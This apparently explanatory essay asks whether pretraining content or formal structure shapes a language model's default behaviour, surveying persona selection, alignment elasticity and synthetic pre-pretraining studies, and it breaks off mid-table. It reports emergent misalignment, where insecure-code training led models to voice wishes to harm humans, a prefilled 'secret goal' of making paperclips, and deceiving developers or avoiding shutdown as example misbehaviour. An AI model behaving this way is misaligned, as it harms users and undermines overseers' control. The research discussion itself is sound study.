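# Content and structure in pretraining: where a language model's default behaviour comes from

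## What behavioural prior, content and structure mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have been trained further to act as assistants, and most discussion of their values concerns that further training. But a language model already has behavioural tendencies before then, and these make up its *behavioural prior*. For example, given the opening of a scene in which an AI system could cheat on a test, some models continue it with cheating more often than others.

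A language model's default behaviours could come from the content of its training text, meaning the facts and opinions in it, and its characters and how they act. They could also come from the text's formal structure, meaning patterns such as nesting and repetition that would remain if the words meant nothing. The network's design and random starting point could also contribute, since they make some outcomes more likely whatever the data. People who hope to improve a model's values by filtering or adding training text are assuming that those values come at least partly from content.

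### How developers make a model

A program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole text:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

During training, a procedure called an optimiser adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that came next in a human-written passage. This objective doesn't depend on whether the passage is true or admirable, so a token in a poisoner's monologue from a novel counts as much as a token of advice in a medical leaflet.

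*Pretraining* is this procedure at enormous scale. The Allen Institute for AI has published every step of training for its Olmo 3 models, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). *Midtraining* followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The models then trained on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom them to long documents. The result is a *base model*. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. The model imitates example conversations, trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and goes through reinforcement learning, in which good answers earn a reward. For the larger Olmo 3 model, training the base took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

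Developers usually introduce values late in this sequence. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for a family of open Swiss models in which the last step trains the smaller model on a published charter of principles.

The boundaries between training stages are not firm. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition, and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, normally with less data than the former and more than the latter. Olmo 3's midtraining data already include instructions and worked reasoning. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model that went further, with long chains of reasoning in every pretraining and midtraining phase and in most of the midtraining mix. A recent base model may therefore have trained on a lot of assistant-like text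 before post-training, so its default behaviour may not reflect the open web.

### What a base model does by default

A base model continues text. Given a list of quiz questions, it will probably produce more quiz questions, as a teaching page from the University of New Mexico explains. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building language models, gives the example of a forum thread, which the model may continue instead of answering the request in it. To learn what a base model values, one therefore has to ask what it produces when the context calls for a particular speaker.

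Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, build this into a definition. Their "alignment prior" is the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt conditions it to act as a particular persona. A persona is a character with stable traits and values that the model can simulate, and misaligned behaviour here means things like deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. In symbols:

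P(behaviour | persona, situation)

A single base model therefore has many such distributions, including one for a careful assistant and a quite different one for the villain of a thriller. The distribution that matters most in practice is the one for a prompt that specifies an AI assistant and little else, because post-training starts from there.

The behavioural prior is the same idea applied more broadly. It covers any tendency, including flattery and caution with money as well as deception. It also covers how the finished assistant behaves in situations where post-training gave no guidance. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means a distribution over possibilities before new evidence arrives. Post-training corresponds to the evidence. On one account, the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), post-training elicits and refines one of the many characters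 that the model has learned to simulate. Tice and colleagues point out that much alignment work has instead assumed that pretraining produces a capable but fairly neutral model and that later stages supply the values.

### Content, formal structure and the learner

Suppose a short story describes an AI system that finds a flaw in its own test and reports it instead of exploiting it. The system's reporting of the flaw is part of the story's content. Formal structure includes patterns such as an opening quotation mark being followed by a closing one, or a name from the first line reappearing in the last.

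Content and structure are harder to separate than this suggests. If every word in a corpus were replaced with an arbitrary symbol, always the same symbol for the same word, a human reader would find the result meaningless. A network that starts from random weights would lose nothing, because English words were arbitrary symbols to it from the start. The symbol for "robot" would still appear near the symbol for "betrayed", and the network would still learn the association. With a fresh set of symbols for each document, names would still recur and brackets would still close, but no association between "robot" and "betrayed" could build up across documents. What survives this second treatment is formal structure, and most of what is lost is content. The division is imperfect, because the tendency of "the" to come before a noun is also lost, and few people would call that content.

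Researchers can also generate data that never had any meaning. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) use a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. A small random network defines the rule for how each cell changes at every step based on its neighbours, and each sequence gets a new rule. The researchers turn the successive grids into tokens and train a language model to predict them. The cells don't stand for anything, but to predict them well, the model has to work out the hidden rule from the earlier part of the sequence. Lee and colleagues suspect that ordinary text is useful for pretraining because of structure like this, not its semantics.

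The learner's own biases come from its architecture, initial weights and optimiser, regardless of the data. They are easiest to see before training begins. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 10,000 random token sequences to untrained transformers, the architecture behind most language models. With a vocabulary of roughly 50,000, an unbiased network would rank any given token as the most likely next token about 0.002% of the time. One untrained network with 1.2 billion weights ranked the same token first for 10.2% of the sequences. With a different random seed, and so different initial weights, a different token came first most often. Li and colleagues trace the effect to two parts of the architecture. One pushes the internal representations of unrelated inputs towards a common direction, and the attention layers, which mix information across positions, push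 them further.

The size of the effect varies a lot, though. In a small network of another common design, the favourite token came first less than 0.1% of the time. After training on web text, the correlation with the initial pattern was small, though reliably higher than for a network with another seed. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that the influence of initial weights fades as training goes on. A bias toward one token on random input is also very different from a tendency to deceive. The more serious possibility is that two architectures learn different lessons from the same stories, and experiments on untrained networks cannot settle that.

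### Competence and disposition

A model may be able to write a convincing lie and hardly ever do so. *Competence* is what a model can do, *disposition* what it tends to choose. The two behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard formula of educational testing, in which the chance of success on a task rises with ability θ and falls with difficulty b:

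P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The constant a sets how sharp the rise is. More ability never hurts. For a disposition (they call it a propensity) they use two such curves back to back, with a lower limit l, an upper limit u and a scaling constant A:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Success is now likely only inside a band. One example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half, and $500 with a probability of one in a hundred. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A model with far too little risk aversion chooses the $500, one with somewhat too much chooses the $10, and only those in between choose the $30. If the band's upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for ability.

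A model that gets better at tasks doesn't necessarily get a better disposition. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure would use dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely independent of safety propensity. But low capability can distort measurements of disposition, because a model that can't follow a multiple-choice question will pick the bad option about half the time by chance. Tice and colleagues put a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions into midtraining partly to avoid this problem.

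Most evidence on formal structure is about competence. Lee and colleagues measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, how fast it learns to, and how it scores on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning. Most evidence on content is about disposition. Tice and colleagues say their metrics reflect "propensities rather than execution". A finding that meaningless data speeds up learning is therefore fully compatible with a finding that stories about AI change how often a model picks the deceptive option. Lee and colleagues also sketch a long-term plan in which all early training uses synthetic data, but even then the model would acquire semantics from a limited, curated body of text at the end. It could acquire dispositions from the content of that text too.

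### What "how much" can mean

Suppose a laboratory has two corpora and two network designs. Corpus A contains many stories of treacherous AI systems, and corpus B replaces them with stories of trustworthy ones. The laboratory trains one model for each of the four combinations of corpus and design, then counts how often each model picks the bad option in a set of test scenarios. The counts in this example are invented.

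| | Corpus A | Corpus B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network X | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Network Y | 40% | 16% | 28% |
| Average | 50% | 18% | 34% |

The main effect of the corpus is the difference between the column averages, 32 points. The main effect of the network is the difference between the row averages, 12 points. But changing the corpus makes a difference of 40 points in network X and only 24 in network Y. This 16-point gap is the interaction, which cannot be attributed to either factor alone.

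Analysis of variance, the usual statistical tool, divides the variation in such a table into shares. It squares half of each main effect and a quarter of the interaction gap, which gives 256, 36 and 16, a total of 308. The corpus therefore accounts for 83% of the variation, the network for 12% and the interaction for 5%. The 83% describes variation within this table, so it doesn't show that behaviour in general is 83% content.

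Suppose the laboratory now replaces corpus B with corpus C, which is corpus A without a few of its worst stories. After training on C, network X picks the bad option 52% of the time and network Y picks it 36% of the time.

| | A against B | A against C |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of corpus | 32 points | 6 points |
| Main effect of network | 12 points | 18 points |
| Interaction gap | 16 points | 4 points |
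| Share of corpus | 83% | 10% |
| Share of network | 12% | 89% |
| Share of interaction | 5% | 1% |

The networks and corpus A are unchanged. The share of content fell from 83% to 10% because the laboratory compared two corpora that hardly differ.

Geneticists had the same argument about genes and environment. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 essay, observed that if two men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and brick. Shares of variance don't solve this problem, because they describe only the particular mix of genes and environments in one population at one time. A factor can have a small share either because it has a weak effect or because it varies little in that population. The philosopher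 Northcott later extended the argument against using analysis of variance to measure the strength of causes.

This warning matters in practice for language models because most large training corpora draw on the same web and so overlap heavily. Content could account for little of the variation in a disposition across existing models, yet training on new documents unlike anything now on the web could still change that disposition drastically. Similarly, Lewontin points out that a simple change of environment could completely alter a trait that is entirely heritable in a population today.

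We can still usefully ask how much a specific change alters a specific behaviour when everything else is held fixed. In the invented laboratory, swapping A for B in network X lowers the rate of bad choices by 40 points. Lewontin wanted a full table of such results, covering every combination of causes, instead of a figure for each cause's share.

### Which evidence can isolate what

No one has filled in that table for real models, so the evidence is partial. Some experiments begin training on meaningless data, which removes content, so any benefit over a network without that phase must come from formal structure (or from the extra computation, if the comparison doesn't account for it). Experiments that pretrain one architecture on different text come closest to isolating content, but they require a lot of computation. Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of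 processor time on high-end chips, too much for them to repeat the runs with other random seeds. Training an existing model on additional documents takes far less computation, but it measures how new text changes an existing prior and doesn't show how that prior arose.

Comparing existing models takes even fewer resources, but it mixes several causes. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) crossed two pretrained models with two sets of instruction data and found that human-like biases in judgement followed the pretrained model more than the instructions. Its two main models differ in both architecture and corpus, so the result points to pretraining but doesn't separate the effect of content from that of the network. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025)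 varied architecture and corpus and found very similar learning trajectories throughout. But it measured word prediction, and its corpora were two large collections of mostly English text, so the comparison is more like A against C than A against B.

Surprising evidence comes from *subliminal learning*, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data in which a reader would find nothing related to that trait, such as lists of numbers.

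## What theories of pretraining predict

Of the theories covered here, the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in February 2026, gives content the largest role in a model's default behaviour. In one of their examples, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To predict the rest of the story, a network has to represent what David wants and what he might do about it. Predicting a forum argument, a politician's speech or a film script with a robot in it requires the same kind of representation. Pretraining therefore teaches the network to simulate a very large cast of characters.

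A base model can already play an assistant if its prompt is laid out as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant". Post-training then narrows down who the Assistant is. Each training example pairs an input x with an approved response y, which favours characters who would say y in reply to x. The strictest form of the theory treats this as Bayes' rule:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) · P(character)

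The last term is the prior from pretraining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being a conscientious programmer and 1% to its being a malicious one. Suppose also that the malicious programmer is 100 times as likely to add an unrequested security hole to some code. After one example of such code, the two are about equally probable, and after two, the probability of the malicious programmer is about 99%. The model also becomes more likely to do other things that malicious characters tend to do.

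The idea appeared before it had this name. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a model like GPT-3 is a simulator, distinct from the characters it simulates. A character can have goals even if the simulator has none. Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea is new, and they list janus among several forerunners. Their contribution is to spell out what it implies for post-training and to collect the evidence.

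### Evidence for persona selection

Some of the evidence comes from odd behaviour that post-training would be unlikely to reward. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, ending with a mention of its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. This suggests that the model draws on stories about AI when it has to supply a missing detail about the character it is playing. The test doesn't show that the model has such a goal when nobody prompts it, because the opening words already called for an AI with a secret.

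How models generalise from narrow training is more informative. When Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, the models went on to express a wish to harm humans, a result known as emergent misalignment. On the persona account, the training made a malicious programmer persona more probable. The account also explains why the effect goes away if the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, since writing it on request is no sign of malice. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Describing a character had changed how the model played it, and people who add stories about good AI systems to training data hope for the same effect.

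Wang and colleagues found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when such representations form. They had each of 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model continue text about a character described as, for example, evil or harmless. The persona vector is the difference between the network's average internal activity in the two cases. Adding that vector to a model's activity while it writes makes its output more evil.

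Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints also worked on the finished assistant, which suggests that post-training kept the representation rather than building a new one. The four traits in the study developed at different speeds. Evil was close to full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar continuity for emotions, which a simple classifier can detect equally well from the internal activity of base models and assistants. These results establish that the characters are available before post-training, but not that the number of evil characters in the corpus determines how often the assistant behaves badly.

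### Objections to the persona account

One objection is that the theory explains its best cases only in hindsight. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so if the models had stayed friendly after training on it, a supporter could have said that the theory predicted that too. Supporters can reply that the vulnerabilities in the training examples look more like sabotage than carelessness, and that in other cases the theory could not so easily have explained the opposite result. For instance, models trained to use archaic names for birds also started saying that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century, and people who use those names are far more likely to belong to that century. The objection still has some force, because the prediction depends on how probable each response is for each character, and nobody measured those probabilities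 beforehand.

Another difficulty is that post-training changes more than what the Assistant says. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. On heads, the user would ask for a probability puzzle to be solved, a task the model tends to prefer. On tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. If the post-trained model were purely a simulator, the Assistant's preferences should not affect its predictions of how a coin lands. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, but they acknowledge that other theories can also explain the result, including one in which the network has preferences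 of its own. They conclude that the strict Bayesian version is somewhat too strong.

They are also unsure how complete the theory is. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that only plays the Assistant. At the other, the network is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and all the goals belong to the Assistant. In between, the network might contain a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If post-training rewarded keeping users engaged, this mechanism could learn to change character whenever a user lost interest. The system would then behave as if it had the goal of holding the user's attention, even though no single character had that goal.

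Long reinforcement learning makes these possibilities more serious. Networks have learned superhuman chess and Go from random weights with no human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require characters from text. Marks and colleagues think language models will still mostly reuse their characters, because that is the easiest way to fit examples of helpful conversation. But they expect much larger post-training to create more room for behaviour that doesn't come from those characters. They did not have the impression that the theory worked less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. That is an informal judgement by people who use the theory, and training on tasks unlike anything in human text would test the theory harder.

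### Pretraining as universal induction

A different tradition emphasises general computation over characters. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) introduces it with an old analogy. A monkey hitting typewriter keys at random will eventually produce the works of Shakespeare, but a monkey typing random computer programs will produce them sooner, because language has regularities and a program that prints the works can be shorter than the works themselves.

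The mathematics behind this goes back to Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. Feed random bits to a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. A particular program of length L bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so the probability of getting some output x is the sum over all programs that print it:

m(x) = Σ 2⁻ᴸ⁽ᵖ⁾, over all programs p that output x

This is the universal distribution. Solomonoff induction uses it to predict how a sequence will continue. Programs that disagree with the sequence so far drop out, and the rest vote on the next symbol, with shorter programs getting more weight. The method needs no advance knowledge of where the sequence comes from. If a computable process generates data with probabilities p(x), then for some constant c that does not depend on x:

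m(x) ≥ 2⁻ᶜ · p(x)

The constant is roughly the length in bits of a program for the process. If that program is 100 bits long, the universal predictor's total penalty for not knowing it is about 100 bits, however much data there is. Over a million symbols, this is a ten-thousandth of a bit per symbol. By a well-known theorem, no learner beats any other when we average over all possible tasks, but Bloem avoids this result by assuming only that the data come from some computation.

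Nobody can compute the universal distribution exactly, because some programs never finish. But a network trained on the output of many random programs can approximate it, as *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) proposed. Bloem uses small random neural networks as the programs. Each turns random characters into a partly predictable string, and some strings pass through further random networks, which adds more layers of structure. Bloem then trains a transformer on about 20 million of these strings.

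Bloem tested the transformer on real text without any further training. It needed far fewer than the 8 bits per character that pure guessing would require on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code, and it beat a simple statistical model that predicts each character from up to five before it. Larger transformers did better still. With further training on Wikipedia or Linux code, the pretrained network reached its final level about a million examples sooner than one starting from random weights. This shows that structure transferred, but it doesn't show that pretraining reduced total computation, because the comparison leaves out the 20 million synthetic strings. The transformer also failed to beat the simple model on most of the artificial test problems, including some that a truly universal predictor would solve easily.

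Bloem concludes that networks mainly learn "general computational structure" from data like these, rather than knowledge of the world. Natural text seems to teach some of this structure too, since training on Wikipedia or Linux code also improved predictions on unrelated data. Lee and colleagues apply the same reasoning in training on cellular automata.

### How both accounts can hold

The two accounts are compatible because they explain different things. Universal induction mainly explains competence, in particular how a network picks up an unfamiliar rule from its context, while persona selection explains disposition. Bloem notes that a model trained only on random computation cannot contain social biases from data. For the same reason, it cannot contain personas such as a treacherous robot or a kindly doctor.

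The mathematics of universal induction also implies that the content of pretraining data should matter most when the prompt is short. A bad prior adds a fixed number of bits to the total prediction loss, and this becomes negligible as the data grow. But a prompt consisting of "You are an AI assistant" and a description of a dilemma is very short and compatible with many characters, so the choice between them depends heavily on the prior. Even a network with excellent general methods of inference would need to get that prior from somewhere, and text about AI systems is an obvious source.

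If structure shapes a model's abilities and content shapes its values, training on structured but meaningless data should improve learning and reasoning without giving the model any particular values. Changing what the text says about AI should change the model's choices with little effect on its abilities. Either prediction could be wrong. For example, early training on formal structure might affect which lessons a model later draws from stories, and dividing the variance into separate shares for structure and content would hide that interaction.

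### Alignment elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) argues that post-training only superficially overwrites any prior that pretraining supplies. The paper uses the term *elasticity* for a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour under further training.

Their argument treats a language model as a compressor. A text to which the model gives probability P takes −log₂ P bits to encode, so predicting a dataset well and compressing it well are the same thing. Now take a large dataset D₁, standing for pretraining, and a much smaller one D₂, standing for alignment. Add a third dataset D₃ that is smaller again. The model's compression of both earlier datasets gets worse, but not equally:

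(loss of fit to D₂) / (loss of fit to D₁) ≈ constant × |D₁| / |D₂|

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weak spring more than the stiff one. Tice and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in the first stage of post-training, a ratio of nearly 140. If the constant were one, a little extra training would damage the fit to the alignment data about 140 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

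The theorem assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together, so it does not account for the order of training. Real models are trained on the alignment data last, and recent data can have much more influence than their volume suggests. The theorem also relies on an assumption about how probability is spread over the texts in each dataset. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the theorem's main theoretical limitation.

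Their experiments are separate evidence. In one, they saved three successive checkpoints while fine-tuning a model, then trained later checkpoints on the output of earlier ones and the reverse. Training towards an earlier checkpoint produced a lower training loss than training towards a later one in every comparison, though sometimes only just (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). In another, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples had higher scores at first, but their scores fell faster during the second round of training. Scores also fell faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

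Later work has confirmed the rebound but not the whole explanation. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the rebound runs both ways, with models trained in misaligned behaviour losing it after a few steps on harmless data. Elasticity therefore isn't specific to bad behaviour, and the same pull might help preserve good values from pretraining. They also found that safety training on narrow, repetitive examples wore off faster than training on varied ones, even when the later data had nothing to do with safety. Data volume alone doesn't explain that, or what happened when they repeated the original training after a reversal. The reversal had brought all the models back to about the same score, but those with more of the first training relearned it faster, so some effect of that training had remained.

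Other results fit the volume claim badly. Tice and colleagues trained their models further on about 728 million tokens of harmless data and did not see the reversion that elasticity predicts. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits made models harder to corrupt with hostile prompts or harmful fine-tuning than a baseline with the same computation. The method of post-training evidently matters as well as the amount. The evidence still supports elasticity's claim that small amounts of fine-tuning are often easy to undo, but there is much weaker support for its claim that models revert in proportion to the volume of their pretraining data.

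### A prediction about frequencies

The persona account can be turned into a numerical prediction with one further assumption, that a model plays an AI character in proportion to how AI characters behave in its training text. Prediction training gives a reason to expect this. Suppose that a share q of passages about an AI system facing a choice show it behaving badly, and the model gives bad behaviour a probability p. Its average loss is

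−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. A model that cannot tell the passages apart in advance does best by matching their frequency.

In an invented corpus, AI characters account for 0.1% of the tokens, and 60% of those characters behave badly. The table gives amounts of text as percentages of the original corpus.

| Change to the corpus | Bad AI characters | Good AI characters | Bad share |
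|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.04 | 60% |
| Remove half of the bad examples | 0.03 | 0.04 | 43% |
| Add 1% of good examples | 0.06 | 1.04 | 5% |
| Add 1% of bad examples | 1.06 | 0.04 | 96% |

Text about AI is such a small part of the corpus that adding good examples equal to 1% of the corpus would outnumber it ten to one. Adding good examples therefore lowers the bad share far more than removing half of the bad ones. The returns diminish, however. Adding 0.9% would cut the bad share to 6%, and cutting it to 0.6% would take 9.9%. If a developer removed all text about AI, the formula would give zero divided by zero, and the model would have to base its AI character on something else, perhaps people in similar jobs.

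Real models might depart from these figures for several reasons. A model may treat a robot in a novel and a customer-service assistant as different kinds of character, so that counting them together is a mistake. It may also learn that synthetic documents are a separate genre. And frequencies may predict the behaviour of a base model better than that of the assistant made from it. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compared two schedules that presented the same amount of misaligned data in a different order. At the end of pretraining, the models were about equally likely to produce misaligned text, but after fine-tuning on aligned examples, one produced much less of it than the other. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), models that had seen documents about a desired persona from the start of pretraining scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against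 49.3% for ordinary models, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training.

For a base model, the prediction is still specific: good examples should cut bad behaviour to about 5%, and the same quantity of bad examples should raise it to about 96%. Tice and colleagues' results can test this, because they added synthetic documents of each kind, at roughly 1% of the data, to the same web text in separate pretraining runs.

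## Experiments that train first on data without meaning

If formal structure shapes a model's abilities, a network should learn language faster after training on meaningless patterns. Researchers now test this mostly through *pre-pretraining*, a short phase of training on synthetic data before ordinary pretraining on text. Because extra training steps alone could help, the better studies compare this phase with an equally long first phase on ordinary text.

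### Music, paired symbols and simple exercises

In an early experiment, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020, *Learning Music Helps You Read*) trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time, on various kinds of data. They then retrained only the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, on Spanish and kept all other weights frozen. The first vocabulary and the Spanish one had no tokens in common, so a network could carry over to Spanish only what it had learned about how tokens relate to each other.

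The measure was perplexity, which depends on the probability that a model gives to a text of n tokens:

perplexity = P(x₁, …, xₙ)^(−1/n)

A model with a perplexity of 100 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better.

Networks first trained on random Spanish words had a perplexity of 493 on real Spanish. Networks first trained on piano music had a perplexity of 256, and those first trained on Java code without comments had 139. The music used only 310 different tokens, so a resemblance to Spanish vocabulary can't explain why it helped more than the random words did.

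To find out which structure helped, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky made two artificial corpora in which every number appears in a pair. The pairs nest like brackets in one corpus, as in 5 8 8 5, and can cross in the other, as in 5 8 5 8. Nested pairs gave a perplexity of 171, and crossing pairs did equally well. The crossing corpus is almost the same as the random one, except that each token appears twice. Nesting was therefore unnecessary, and the network only had to learn that one token can predict another some distance away.

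*On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2021) reports much the same result in a small transformer. Chiang and Lee pretrained it on about 100 million artificial tokens, assigned each token to an unrelated English one, and fine-tuned the whole network on six English tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Without pretraining, the model averaged 61.6 on these tasks.

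| Pretraining data | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | +20.5 |
| Kannada, a language of southern India | +14.7 |
| Crossing pairs, up to 128 tokens apart | +14.5 |
| Nested pairs | +12.0 |
| Crossing pairs, up to 2 tokens apart | +7.2 |
| Random tokens with English word-pair frequencies | +2.2 |
| Uniformly random tokens | −0.2 |

Training first on pairs of meaningless numbers was nearly as useful as training first on a human language other than English. The distance between the paired tokens made a large difference but, as before, nesting did not.

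Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, asked how simple the synthetic data could be. They measured how much of the performance gap between no pretraining and text pretraining each synthetic exercise closed, averaged over six tasks. LIME, a set of symbol-substitution exercises modelled on forms of logical inference, closed 67%. Set, which involves copying a sequence without its repeats (a a c b a b becomes a c b), closed 65%. Plain copying closed 46%.

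They then took a network that had trained on synthetic data and replaced its weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread in each part of the network. This erased everything specific that the network had learned, but the network still closed 39% of the gap. Much of the benefit in these small models may therefore have come from a better scale for the initial weights. Training on synthetic data also took more steps than training on text and helped less, since 30,000 steps on LIME closed 67% of the gap and 10,000 steps on Wikipedia closed 77%.

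These experiments went straight from the first phase to Spanish embeddings or a particular task, so they did not test whether any benefit would last through a full pretraining run on text.

### Bracket languages

The Dyck language *k*-Dyck is the set of all correctly balanced strings of brackets of *k* types. With three types, ( [ { } ] ) is valid, but ( [ ) ] is not, because the round bracket closes before the square one inside it. A looser version, *k*-Shuffle Dyck, also allows ( [ ) ].

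With only one type of bracket, a reader can check a string by counting. At each position i, let

depth(i) = opening brackets so far − closing brackets so far

The string is valid if the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. For k-Shuffle Dyck, the reader keeps a separate count for each bracket type. k-Dyck requires more than counting, because each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open, and finding that bracket requires comparing positions in the string.

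Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, proposed that a formal language must meet two conditions to help a transformer learn natural language. It must have hierarchical structure, as English has when one clause sits inside another. A transformer must also be able to learn its rule in a way that generalises to strings longer than those in training. They treat the second condition as met if the rule can be written in C-RASP, a restricted programming language that can count tokens but can't freely compare pairs of positions. 1-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck pass this test, but k-Dyck fails, as does a language in which every string is a sequence followed by an exact copy of itself.

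They pre-pretrained models of 160 million weights on each language and then trained them on about 665 million tokens of web text. k-Shuffle Dyck produced the lowest final loss, followed by k-Dyck. Both did better than an equivalent first phase on more web text. The copying language never helped, and random strings made the final loss worse. k-Shuffle Dyck worked best at 500 steps, or about 30 million tokens, and longer training on it reduced the benefit. With that short first phase, a model with a billion weights reached the baseline's final loss using 33% fewer tokens in total (1.10 billion instead of 1.63 billion).

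The results support the two conditions only in part. The copying language has no hierarchy and fails the C-RASP criterion, so its failure doesn't show which condition matters. k-Dyck, which fails the C-RASP criterion, beat 1-Dyck, which meets both conditions. The earlier experiments with crossing pairs also cast doubt on the need for hierarchy. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the gains in larger models to better retrieval from earlier text.

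Hu and colleagues have stronger evidence that the network uses what it learned from brackets when it processes language. Attention layers contain many *heads*, each of which selects earlier tokens to draw on. They identified the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets, trained the model on text, then disabled the other half. The model predicted text much better with the bracket heads than with a random half. They also generated imitation data with the same frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples as k-Shuffle Dyck but without its rule. These data helped less than the real strings, so local statistics don't account for the whole benefit.

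### Neural cellular automata

Bracket languages have one fixed rule, which a network can learn once and for all. In the cellular automata of Lee and colleagues, every sequence has a new rule. The classic example of a cellular automaton is Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. Lee and colleagues replace the hand-written rule with a small random network, and their program produces each training sequence as follows:

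1. It gives the small network new random weights, which stay fixed for the whole sequence.
2. It fills a 12 by 12 grid with random states from 0 to 9.
3. For every cell, the network reads the 3 by 3 block around it and gives each of the ten states a score. The cell almost always takes the state with the highest score. All cells change at once, and the edges of the grid wrap around, so every cell has eight neighbours.
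4. The program repeats the third step to produce a series of grids.
5. It cuts each grid into 36 blocks of 2 by 2 cells. Four cells with ten states each allow 10⁴ = 10,000 different blocks, and each block is one token. A block with states 3, 1, 4 and 1 becomes token 3 + 1·10 + 4·100 + 1·1,000 = 1,413.
6. It compresses the series with gzip, a common compression program that replaces repeated stretches with short references. If the compressed file is no more than half the size of the original, the program discards the series and starts again with a new rule.

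The last step removes rules that are too easy, such as those that freeze the grid after a few steps. The transformer has to infer the rule from the grids in its sequence, and a full sequence of 2,048 tokens holds about 53 of them.

Lee and colleagues trained transformers with 400 million to 3 billion weights on 164 million of these tokens. They then replaced the embedding and output layers, which are specific to a vocabulary, and pretrained the models on text, mathematics or code. They compared this with no first phase and with equally long first phases on brackets and on two collections of web text. For the 1.6-billion-weight model, the final perplexities were:

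| First phase | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
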